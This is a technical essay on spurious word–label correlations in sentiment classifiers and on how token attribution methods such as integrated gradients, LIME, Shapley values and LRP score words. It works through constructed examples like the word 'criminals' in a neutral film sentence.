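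Real texts are far from that balance. If people negated the verb in 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" would be positive. Gardner and colleagues would have to call this correlation an artifact, but it arises only because people negate less often than they affirm. Eisenstein concludes that in any realistic grammar almost every word will be correlated with the label to some extent. A departure from 50% is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense.

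Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different problem with balancing single words. In a training set made up of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", each word appears equally often in positive and negative examples. A classifier could still memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Researchers would therefore have to balance pairs of words too, then triples, and so on. Once they had balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the data would contain nothing to learn from. This is a serious objection to using the condition as a recipe for training data, but it doesn't refute the condition as a description of what a competent reader does.

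### The causal definition

Eisenstein's distinction belongs to a causal account of spurious correlations. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two conditions for such a correlation. First, some factor is informative about both the text and the label in the training data. Second, the link between that factor and the label isn't guaranteed to hold outside that data. For the word "criminals", the factor might be the film's genre.

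*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a film's genre can become linked with its ratings. Fans of romantic comedies may rate everything higher than horror fans do. Or a dataset may include only films with at least 100 reviews, a number that only excellent horror films reach. In the second case, a classifier would learn to treat horror vocabulary as praise.

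Veitch and colleagues' requirement for a classifier *f* is that

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

Here X(z) is the text as it would be if the irrelevant factor had the value z and everything else stayed the same. The prediction should be the same for both values of z. Since nobody observes both versions of a real review, someone has to decide which factor is irrelevant and what the altered text would look like. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that any useful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge of the subject.

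A word's weight can change between subjects without its link to the label being an error. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, "boring" might deserve a stronger negative weight in book reviews than in kitchen appliance reviews, but its link to the label is still genuine. Causal links do tend to be more stable, because word frequencies vary more from one kind of text to another than word meanings do. For example, a website's users might prefer sushi to pizza, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint.

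### "Criminals", "Spielberg" and "amazing"

Under both accounts, the link between "criminals" and the label is an error in the sentence about the documentary. The word's share of 75% violates Gardner and colleagues' condition, even if a search of 28,000 words would narrowly miss it. Changing the sentence's "two criminals" to "two chefs" leaves its praise and criticism unchanged. But the causal verdict depends on the sentence. "The producers are criminals" is an insult, and replacing "criminals" with "geniuses" turns it into a compliment.

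*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) provides two measures of how a word affects a text's label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another suitable one would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would give it the label in question. Both can be averaged over many contexts. For "criminals" in film reviews, both are presumably low but above zero.

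"Spielberg" is an easier case. Chew and colleagues' figure of 92% positive in SST-2 corresponds to r = 0.91, and a word that one-sided would need only about 35 occurrences to exceed the cut-off of 4.96. The link is also usually spurious in causal terms, but there are exceptions. Joshi and colleagues mention "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title of another film conveys the whole judgement, as a director's name could.

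Gardner and colleagues treat the correlation between "amazing" and praise as an artifact like any other, while Eisenstein considers it a genuine link, since replacing "amazing" with "dull" in "The acting was amazing" reverses the opinion. Joshi and colleagues take a position in between. They define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes almost every word slightly spurious, and they admit that this is too strict to apply literally. In practice, they advise accepting words with high sufficiency. They also point out that a classifier has to rely on some words that are insufficient alone, such as "not". The classifier goes wrong when it ignores the other words that matter, for example by labelling every review that contains "not" as negative.

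A word's causal effect is harder to measure than to define. In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) studied "love" in IMDB reviews. Reviews containing the word were 18.4% more likely to be positive, but they estimated that the word itself raised the probability of a positive label by only 2.9%. The difference presumably comes from other words that tend to appear with "love". Some uses of the word express no opinion of the film, as in a negative review that mentions "the girl he loves".

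The 2.9% does not show that "love" is mostly spurious, because a word's estimated effect can be small when other words express the same sentiment. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of words that clearly express sentiment in Kindle reviews. On average, a positive word raised the probability of a positive label by 0.547 when the rest of the sentence contained equal numbers of positive and negative words, but by only 0.239 when the rest contained three more positive words than negative ones. Similarly, a sentence containing "excellent and marvelous" is still favourable without "excellent". A long IMDB review usually has many such words, so each of them will seem to matter little. A developer who discarded every word with a small estimated effect could therefore lose words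 that express sentiment, such as "excellent", as well as topical words such as "Spielberg".

### Is "criminals" simply a negative word?

One objection is that the classifier has made no mistake about "criminals" because the word really is negative. Published sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words scored for how positive or negative they are, seem to support this. In *AFINN* (Nielsen, 2011), a list of English words rated by hand from −5 to +5, "criminals" has a score of −3, the same as "boring" and "dreadful" and one point lower than "disappointing". *Equations and Concepts Averaged Across Sexes*, a table of ratings of social roles, lists "criminal" at −2.67 and "coach" at +1.81 on the first of three scales, which appears to measure how good or bad people consider each role.

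But these scores don't separate core meaning from connotation. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020) explains that an emotion lexicon links both "dejected" and "failure" to sadness, though only "dejected" means sad. AFINN also gives "critics" −2 and "comedy" +1, so a program that added up its scores would lower a film's score whenever the reviewer mentioned other critics. The notes to stdlib's *Negative Opinion Words*, a software package containing another such list, include a warning that a listed word doesn't necessarily imply an opinion in the sentence where it appears.

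The one-word classifier's weight depends on how many of the 80 reviews were positive, not on the word's unpleasant associations. If 60 had been positive, perhaps because the reviews came from a website for fans of crime films, the weight would have been +1.10. A pre-trained model like BERT, however, may have learned those associations from other texts before fine-tuning on reviews.

News is a better test of the objection because it is full of unpleasant subjects. Balahur and colleagues noticed that automatic systems tended to give people negative scores when their names appeared in reports of bad events, such as the financial crisis of 2008, even if those people were trying to help. They therefore tried leaving out words like "crisis" and "disaster" when these also defined the subject of the article. They concluded that ignoring such words worked better, but accuracy changed by five percentage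 points or less in most of their comparisons, so the result only modestly supports separating subject from opinion.

Other findings support the objection. Journalists often avoid openly evaluative words, and *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) reports that describing what people did is a key way of expressing sentiment towards them in the news. *RuSentNE-2023* (2023), on Russian news, likewise notes that readers can infer much of the sentiment from actions, although most of the people and organisations named in news are treated neutrally. Such implicit opinions caused the largest group of errors in Balahur and colleagues' own system. For example, the system classified a quotation about someone "doing favours for friends" as neutral because the quotation contained no sentiment word.

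In the invented news sentence "The minister shared a villa with two criminals", the word "criminals" is the main reason the minister looks bad. If the minister had shared the villa with two surgeons, readers would have no reason to disapprove. For a classifier that measures sentiment towards the minister, "criminals" is therefore real evidence here, and deleting it would lose information. But the same word reflects well on the minister in "The minister put two criminals in prison". Its connotation matters in both sentences, but a fixed negative weight is right only in the first.

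### What the label is supposed to record

Even for film reviews, the result of the causal test can depend on where the labels come from. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three possibilities. A reviewer may choose a rating first and then write a text to justify it, or may describe the experience first and then weigh the good and bad points to reach a rating. In the third case, an annotator reads the finished text and infers the writer's rating.

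In the first case, changing "criminals" to "chefs" in the finished review can't affect the rating, because the reviewer has already chosen it. But the film's subject could have affected the rating if the reviewer dislikes crime films. Testing that would require the review that the same person would have written about a similar film without criminals. Such texts are hard to produce. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* gives the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else the same.

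A word can itself affect the label an annotator chooses, as "Arnold Schwarzenegger" probably did in SST-2. If the raters also chose a more negative score because "criminals" sounded unpleasant, changing the word would change the recorded label. The link would then be causal, but it would still be an error if the label was meant to record the writer's opinion. A causal definition therefore has to refer to the correct label, and someone must define that label before testing words against it.

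The same three words therefore get different verdicts for different purposes:

| What the classifier is meant to find out | "Criminals" | "Spielberg" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the wording has pleasant or unpleasant associations | Genuine evidence | Little or no evidence | Genuine evidence |
| What opinion of the film the text expresses | Usually an error | Usually an error | Genuine, depending on context |
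| What rating a reviewer on the same website probably gave | Useful evidence | Useful evidence | Useful evidence |
| Whether a system can interpret words in combination | An error if used alone | An error if used alone | An error if used alone |

The third purpose is legitimate. Veitch and colleagues say that using genre to predict sentiment may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application. A film distributor who wants to estimate ratings on one website could reasonably use "criminals" as long as the site's users keep the same tastes. The estimate would be unreliable on another website, and it would not show what the texts themselves express.

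Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default assumptions on similar grounds. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless they learn otherwise, and a system that could not do this would miss much of what texts leave unstated. But Schwartz and Stanovsky also recommend building models that can decline to answer when the context is insufficient. A classifier of expressed opinion could then decline to label the sentence about two criminals who moved to Spain. If the training data had the 60/20 split, only 75% of the reviews containing the word were negative, so the 0.88 probability of negative would be too high even as a guess at the reviewer's rating.

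## How token scores are computed

Seven common methods for computing attribution scores each define a token's contribution to a prediction differently. In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit for a text x with n tokens, so a negative score again means that the token moves the prediction towards the negative label.

Two constructed models help to compare the methods. The first is the one-word classifier, f = −1.10 x₁, where x₁ is 1 if the text contains "criminals" and 0 if it does not. The second also responds to "robbery", x₂, but only up to a limit:

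f = −min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The model is saturated because either word alone takes the output to −1, and adding the other doesn't change it. A heist film review containing both words would therefore also get an output of −1.

### Leaving a word out

The simplest method is to remove a token and run the classifier again:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A word's score measures how much the output would change if that word alone were missing. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) remove a word by replacing its vector with zeros. Others delete the word or replace it with a neutral token. The method runs the classifier once on the full text and once more for each word, so the nine-word sentence about the documentary needs ten runs.

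In the one-word model, removing "criminals" changes the output from −1.10 to 0, so the word's score is −1.10 − 0 = −1.10. In the saturated model, removing "criminals" leaves the output at −1 because "robbery" is still present, so the score is −1 − (−1) = 0. "Robbery" also gets 0 for the same reason, although only these two words cause the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that removal can underestimate a word's importance.

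Scoring each word by how much the output changes when it is removed can overestimate the words' combined effect. Suppose a model outputs −1 if a text contains both "organised" and "crime", and 0 otherwise. Removing either word changes the output from −1 to 0, so each word gets a score of −1. The scores add up to −2, twice the actual output.

The classifier may also react to the odd grammar of the shortened text. Without "criminals", the sentence reads "The documentary follows two who moved to Spain". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this problem for images, where the output may change simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data.

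### Gradients

The gradient used for explanation, unlike the one used in training, measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in an input token. Computing it for all tokens together takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

In a neural network each token is a vector, so its gradient, written ∇ᵢf, is also a list of numbers. To get a single score, a developer has to condense the list. Bastings and colleagues compare several ways, including the average of the numbers and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results:

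score of token i = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

A token's score estimates how much of the output would disappear if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

The method used to reduce a gradient to a single number can change both the size and the sign of a token's score. Suppose the vector for "criminals" is (0.6, 0.1) and its gradient is (−2, 1). The gradient's norm is then 2.24, the average of its components is −0.5, and gradient times input is −1.2 + 0.1 = −1.1.

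The norm can't be negative, so it doesn't show which label a word supports. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, scored words with squared gradients, which have the same limitation. For their network, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the ten words with the highest scores for the class "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The network was apparently sensitive to these words, but that doesn't mean they made it more likely to predict "very positive".

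In the one-word model, the gradient is −1.10 whether or not the text contains "criminals". Gradient times input is −1.10 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. In the saturated model, x₁ + x₂ = 2, which is above the limit of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both methods give each word a score of 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the slope along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, an "empty" input such as a list of zero vectors, and runs in a straight line to the real text:

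score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts describes the procedure as mixing the baseline and the real input in gradually changing proportions, computing the gradient for each mixture, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the difference between the real input and the baseline. A token's score is its share of the total change in output as all the tokens move together from the baseline to their real values.

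In the one-word model, the slope is −1.10 everywhere, so the score from a zero baseline is (1 − 0) × −1.10 = −1.10. In the saturated model, both inputs equal α along the path, so their sum is 2α. Each word's slope is −1 until the sum reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. This slope averages −0.5 over the path, so each word's score is −0.5.

Saturation is usually more gradual than this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore give a score of only 0.034, while integrated gradients would give 0.993.

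Integrated gradients requires one forward and one backward pass per step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Another drawback for text is that the intermediate inputs do not correspond to words. Halfway along the path from zero, the classifier processes the embedding of "criminals" multiplied by one half, an input that did not occur in training.

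### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the classifier with a simpler model that behaves similarly for texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by making many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed. They run the classifier on every copy and then fit a linear model,

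g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains word i and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the copies.

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original more closely. The coefficient φᵢ, the score of word i, measures how much the word's presence changes the output across these altered texts. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of words to have a non-zero score.

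LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a large random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop. The copies are random, so two runs can give somewhat different scores.

With the logit as the output, the one-word model gives −1.10 again, because a linear model can match it exactly. In the saturated model, the scores depend on π. Of the four possible copies, the three that contain at least one of the words have an output of −1, and the one that contains neither has an output of 0. If all four have equal weight, each word gets −0.5. If the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word copy ½ and the empty copy ¼, each word gets −0.33. The scores are closer to zero in the second case because copies closer to the original count more, and removing just one word from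 the original doesn't change the output.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Applied to text, it treats the words as players who join one at a time. A word's score is the average change in output when it joins, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

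In the one-word model, adding "criminals" changes the output by −1.10 regardless of order, so its value is −1.10. In the saturated model, whichever of "criminals" and "robbery" is added first lowers the output from 0 to −1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Averaged over the two orders, each word's value is −0.5.

An exact calculation for n words requires 2ⁿ outputs, which is 512 for the sentence about the documentary but about 10⁶⁹ for an average IMDB review of 230 words, so software estimates the scores from a sample of copies. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a more efficient way to make this estimate. They proved that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values if it covers all the copies, drops the limit on the number of words and uses a particular set of weights. LIME's usual weights favour copies that keep most of the words,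 while the Shapley weights favour copies that keep either nearly all of the words or very few. With nine words, a copy that keeps one or eight of them gets 35 times the weight of a copy that keeps four.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing word gets zero, and a word's score never falls when a change to the model increases or preserves the word's contribution in every context. The proof assumes that v(S), the output when only the words in S are present, is already defined, but there is more than one way to define it.

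One option is to fill the gaps with a neutral token or with words from other texts. Another is to average the output over real texts that contain the words in S. Suppose "gang" appears in exactly the same reviews as "criminals", and those reviews are rare. The one-word model does not use "gang", but the average output over real texts with "gang" is −1.10 because they all contain "criminals". Averaging over real texts therefore gives each word a score of about −0.55. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which option is better. Averaging over real texts avoids strange inputs, but it can give a score to a word that the classifier never used, which seems the more serious fault for a developer looking for shortcuts.

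### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. Suppose that unit j computes its value zⱼ by adding up its inputs zᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢⱼ, and a constant called the bias. If the unit has received relevance Rⱼ from the layer above, it passes on to input i the share

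Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by numbers close to zero. A unit with a value of −2.0 may get −1.5 from "criminals", −0.3 from "Spain" and −0.2 from its bias. If its relevance is −1.0, it divides this in proportion, passing −0.75 to "criminals" and −0.15 to "Spain", while −0.10 stays with the bias. The shares each input receives from all the units above it are then added up. A token's score is the part of the output that reaches it in this way. The calculation takes one forward and one backward run.

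These scores can be positive or negative, unlike squared gradients. In the 2017 study, Arras and colleagues found that the score of "not" or "n't" depended on the word after it. The negation counted against the class "very negative" before "waste" or "horrible", and in favour of it before "worth" or "funny". This makes sense because negating a harsh word softens a sentence.

The word's score in the one-word model is −1.10. In the saturated model, the scores depend on the biases. That model can be written as f = −1 + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both words are present, the second term is 0, so the entire output comes from the constant −1. The rule above assigns the entire output to that constant and gives both words 0. Arras and colleagues also describe a version that divides each bias equally among the unit's inputs, which gives each word −0.5.

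The zero is expected because, according to *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016), LRP reduces to gradient times input when every unit in the network is piecewise linear, as the units in this model are. The paper proposes DeepLIFT, which avoids the problem by dividing up the difference between the output and its value at a reference input, rather than the output itself. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives each word a score of −0.5.

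Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, yet LRP and DeepLIFT each score the two networks differently. Scores from methods of this type can therefore depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes, a weakness that gradients do not have. Sarpong and Commey consider this a problem only for some LRP rules and network designs.

### Seven methods side by side

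All the methods can give −1.10 in the one-word model, though the norm of the gradient loses the minus sign. They differ in the saturated model and in cost:

| Method | What the score measures | Runs for nine tokens | Score of each word in the saturated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | Change in output if the word alone is missing | 10 forward | 0 |
| Gradient | Response to a tiny change in the token's vector | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
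| Gradient times input | Estimated loss of output if the vector shrank to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change as all tokens move from the baseline together | 20–300 forward and backward | −0.5 |
| LIME | Effect of the word across randomly shortened texts | Often 1,000 or more forward | −0.33 or −0.5, depending on the weights |
| Shapley values | Average change when the word joins, over all orders | 512 forward if exact | −0.5 |
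| LRP | Part of the output that reaches the token | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 or −0.5, depending on the biases |

Both 0 and −0.5 are valid scores. Removing "criminals" from the heist review would leave the output unchanged, but the two words together are responsible for all of it. The 0 is useful to a developer who wants to know whether editing one word would change the label, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs the −0.5, because zeros for both words would suggest that the classifier had ignored them. Real networks are much more complicated than these two models, and only experiments can show which method finds the responsible word in them.

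### Why some token has to take the blame

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

Σ score of token i = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in the output, because the slopes for all the tokens add up to the total slope along the path, and integrating that gives the total change. Shapley values also add up to the total change, because the changes in any one order do, and so do their averages over orders. LRP scores add up to the output itself, minus whatever stays with the biases. Scores from plain gradients, LIME and leaving a word out have no such guarantee. In the saturated model, where the total change is −1, the scores from leaving words out add up to 0, and those from LIME with unequal weights add up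 to −0.67.

Completeness makes the size of a score meaningful, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. A score of −1.9 out of a total of −2.0 is 95% of the difference in output between the input and the baseline, whereas a gradient norm of 1.9 can only be judged against other norms.

Completeness also makes sentences without an opinion useful for finding shortcuts. The sentence about the documentary has a logit of −2.0. If the baseline has a logit of 0, a complete method has to distribute −2.0 among nine words, none of which expresses an opinion. A word that gets most of that total may be a shortcut. In a harsh review, "boring" and "dreadful" could account for the same total, and a smaller score for "criminals" would be easy to overlook.

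This reasoning depends on a neutral baseline. If the empty input already had a logit of −1.5, the nine words would only have to account for −0.5, and most of the negative verdict would belong to no word at all. Something similar seems to have happened in shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a software tutorial that uses a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews. The baseline there is a text in which a mask token replaces every word, and the software shifts the scale so that this text scores 0. "I really loved this amazing film" then scores 0.472, which the Shapley values divide as follows:

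| I | really | loved | this | amazing | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.147 | −0.019 | 0.156 | 0.008 |

"This movie was terrible and boring", also six words long, has a total score of −1.521, which is 1.993 below the first sentence's total. This gap suggests that the original scale ran from −1 to 1 and that six mask tokens alone scored about 0.52. If so, the praise in the first sentence looks weaker than the criticism in the second only because the classifier gives the mask tokens a positive score.

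Two methods whose scores sum to the same total can still divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values assign ½ to each input, because neither has any effect until the other is present. They concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

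A total near zero doesn't rule out shortcuts. If "criminals" gets −1.9 and "Spielberg" gets +1.9, the scores cancel and the classifier returns a probability of about 0.5, which hides the effect of both words.

### Choosing the baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that developers ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images there is often an obvious answer, such as a black picture, but for text there isn't. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector for every token, although no real word has one. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector roughly represents an unimportant word. Bastings and colleagues also list the average word vector and the vectors of special tokens that stand for padding, a masked word or an unknown word. Each of these could give a different output and different scores.

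The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that if the baseline is the average text and the words are independent, the Shapley value of a word with weight w is

φ = w (x − average of x).

If "criminals" appears in 2% of reviews, its score in a review that contains it is −1.10 × 0.98 = −1.08, almost the same as before. On a website for crime films, where 60% of the reviews might contain the word, the score is only −1.10 × 0.4 = −0.44, and a review without the word gets −1.10 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.66 for the word's absence. The scores differ because the same classifier is now comparing each review with one that probably mentions criminals anyway, instead of with an ordinary review.

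The baseline also affects how the score is divided between words. In the model that responds only when "organised" and "crime" appear together, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each word −0.5. If the baseline already contains "organised", that word gets 0 and "crime" gets −1. Sarpong and Commey derive the second result for the same function with the opposite sign.

A developer can choose a baseline that isolates one word. If the baseline for the documentary sentence is the same sentence with "chefs" in place of "criminals", and each word is a single token, only that token differs. Integrated gradients then gives "criminals" the whole difference between the two outputs and every other token exactly zero. This comparison is much narrower than one with an empty text, but both of its endpoints are sentences that someone might write.

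### Logits, probabilities and pieces of words

Developers can apply most of these methods to the logit or to the probability. Suppose that removing "criminals" always raises the logit by 1.9. In the documentary sentence, the logit rises from −2.0 to −0.1, and the probability of positive rises from 0.12 to 0.48, or 36 percentage points. In a very harsh review, the logit might rise from −6.0 to −4.1, but the probability would rise by only 1.4 points because the other words have already pushed it close to zero. Probabilities show how much a word mattered to the prediction, while logits are better for detecting a word that pushes in the same direction in every text. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues define it, explains probabilities. In the one-word model, it would give "criminals" a score of 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 instead of the logit score of −1.10.

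In a two-class task, using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit changes the size of the token scores but not their order. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and this factor is the same for every token in a text. With integrated gradients, p changes from step to step along the path, so the order of the tokens can change too. This fits Bastings and colleagues' finding that, of the gradient methods they tested, only integrated gradients gave clearly different results for logits and probabilities.

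With three classes, a word's effect on a single logit may not reflect its effect on the predicted probabilities. If "criminals" added 1 to the negative, neutral and positive logits, it would score +1 for each class but leave all three probabilities unchanged.

BERT and related models split less common words into pieces, so "Schwarzenegger" may become several tokens, each with its own score. If three pieces score −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, none stands out next to "boring" at −0.8, but the whole name scores −1.2. Adding the scores makes sense for complete methods, since the total stays the same. Averaging them would give −0.4, and adding gradient norms would tend to favour long words. Leaving out one piece at a time may show no effect, because the classifier can still recognise the name from the rest.

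Even with a complete method, splitting a word into several tokens can increase its share of the score. Suppose the saturated model splits "criminals" into "criminal" and "s", and any one of the tokens "criminal", "s" and "robbery" is enough to reach the limit. Each token then has a Shapley value of −⅓, so "criminals" gets −⅔ and "robbery" gets −⅓. If the Shapley values are computed for whole words instead, each word gets −½. LIME avoids the problem by removing whole words, whatever units the classifier uses.

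### What a score leaves open

A list of scores does not show how the classifier combines the words. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. For example, "criminals" scores −0.5 in the saturated model, where either word is enough, and "crime" scores −0.5 in the model that needs both "organised" and "crime", so a developer who saw only the scores could not tell the two rules apart.

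The scores also don't show how a model came to link a word with a class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Only the training data revealed the reason: "Posting" appeared in 22% of the texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Similarly, a score for "criminals" doesn't show whether a pre-trained model learned the word's link to sentiment from the labelled reviews or from its pre-training texts.

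A token's score does not show whether the model is wrong to link that token to a sentiment. "Dreadful" could get the same score of −1.10 as "criminals", even though only "dreadful" expresses a negative opinion. Sundararajan and colleagues found from their scores that a network for classifying questions treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They had to judge for themselves that this correlation was undesirable, based on their knowledge that a person's name does not determine what kind of answer a question needs.

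## What classifiers do with sentences that express no sentiment

A neutral sentence has no word like "boring" or "excellent" to justify a positive or negative label, so a classifier that confidently assigns one must be relying on something else, such as a topical word, the sentence's style or a general bias towards one label. This kind of shortcut may go unnoticed in a harsh review because the label is still correct, but in a neutral sentence it produces an error that developers can count.

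Developers can run a classifier on thousands of neutral sentences and then check which words the misclassified ones have in common. They don't need to suspect a particular word beforehand, as they would to calculate worst-group accuracy.

### Two labels and no third option

SST-2 leaves out the treebank's neutral sentences, which number 2,242 according to *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019). A classifier trained on SST-2 therefore has to label neutral sentences positive or negative without having seen any in training. Such classifiers are easy to use by accident. In SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, the code requests a sentiment classifier from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without naming one, and the software loads a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2.

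Leaving out neutral sentences also affects the weights of topical words. The one-word classifier learned a weight of −1.10 for "criminals" from 60 negative and 20 positive reviews. Suppose that the corpus had also contained 80 neutral sentences with the word, and that training had treated 0.5 as the correct probability for them. The errors would then cancel when

160p − 20 − 40 = 0, so p = 0.375 and θ = ln(0.375/0.625) = −0.51.

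Including the neutral sentences in the dataset would cut the weight by more than half, because they are evidence that people often mention criminals without giving an opinion.

Kumar (2026), in *The Dark Side of AI Transformers*, tested the SST-2 DistilBERT on 18 invented messages that all began "My flight got delayed". Kumar judged six of them neutral, such as "My flight got delayed, Need an explanation", and the model labelled all six negative. It labelled five of the six positive messages positive, so the word "delayed" alone did not determine the label. The test is tiny, and some readers would also read the neutral messages as complaints.

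The answer format can also affect large language models. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* compares two-way answers with answers on a continuous scale, in sentiment analysis and another task, and reports a consistent bias towards negative judgments. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, made Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between "positive" and "negative" for 500 French product reviews. Each model classified 248 of the 250 negative reviews correctly, but only 229 to 236 of the 250 positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the misclassified positive reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "problème". They don't report how many of the correctly classified positive reviews contained such words, so the words may not have caused the errors. They also left out three-star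 reviews, which are the most likely to be neutral.

### Reading the "criminals" sentence

In the constructed example, the classifier gives "The documentary follows two criminals who moved to Spain" a logit of −2.0, which amounts to odds of about seven to one in favour of negative. The token scores, −1.9 for "criminals" and −0.1 for the other eight words together, account for all of it, so with a complete method the baseline must have a logit of 0. That doesn't show how the classifier treats an ordinary dull sentence. Seldon's tutorial, for example, makes its baseline by replacing every ordinary token with a padding token, and a row of padding is nothing like a sentence. A developer should therefore also run a nearly empty sentence, such as "This is a documentary". Two possible results, again with constructed figures, would lead to different conclusions:

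| Input | Logit | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| "This is a documentary", result A | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| "This is a documentary", result B | −1.6 | 0.83 |
| The full sentence | −2.0 | 0.88 |

With result A, most of the negative score comes from what the full sentence adds, most likely the word "criminals". With result B, the classifier scores a plain statement with no unpleasant word nearly as negatively. A classifier trained only on opinions might, for instance, have learned to treat a lack of praise as negative. With result B, the score of −1.9 would therefore be a poor guide to how much "criminals" mattered.

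A general lean can also come from the class prior, the share of each label in the training data. Without its neutral sentences, the treebank has 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative ones, so a classifier that used only these totals would give every sentence a logit of ln(4,963/4,650) = +0.07, which can't explain −2.0. The SemEval training tweets are less balanced. Without their neutral class, the same calculation gives ln(19,902/7,840) = +0.93, or a 72% probability of positive for a sentence that gives the classifier no other evidence.

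If result A holds and the labels are balanced, the developer can count how often "criminals" occurs with each label. The one-word classifier would learn a weight of −1.9 from counts alone only if about 70 of the 80 reviews were negative, not 60. For a neural network this is a rough guide at best, but a large gap between the actual and required counts suggests that the word got some of its score elsewhere, perhaps from related words in the reviews or from pre-training texts, where "criminals" already had unpleasant connotations. Replacing the word with other nouns would help test these explanations.

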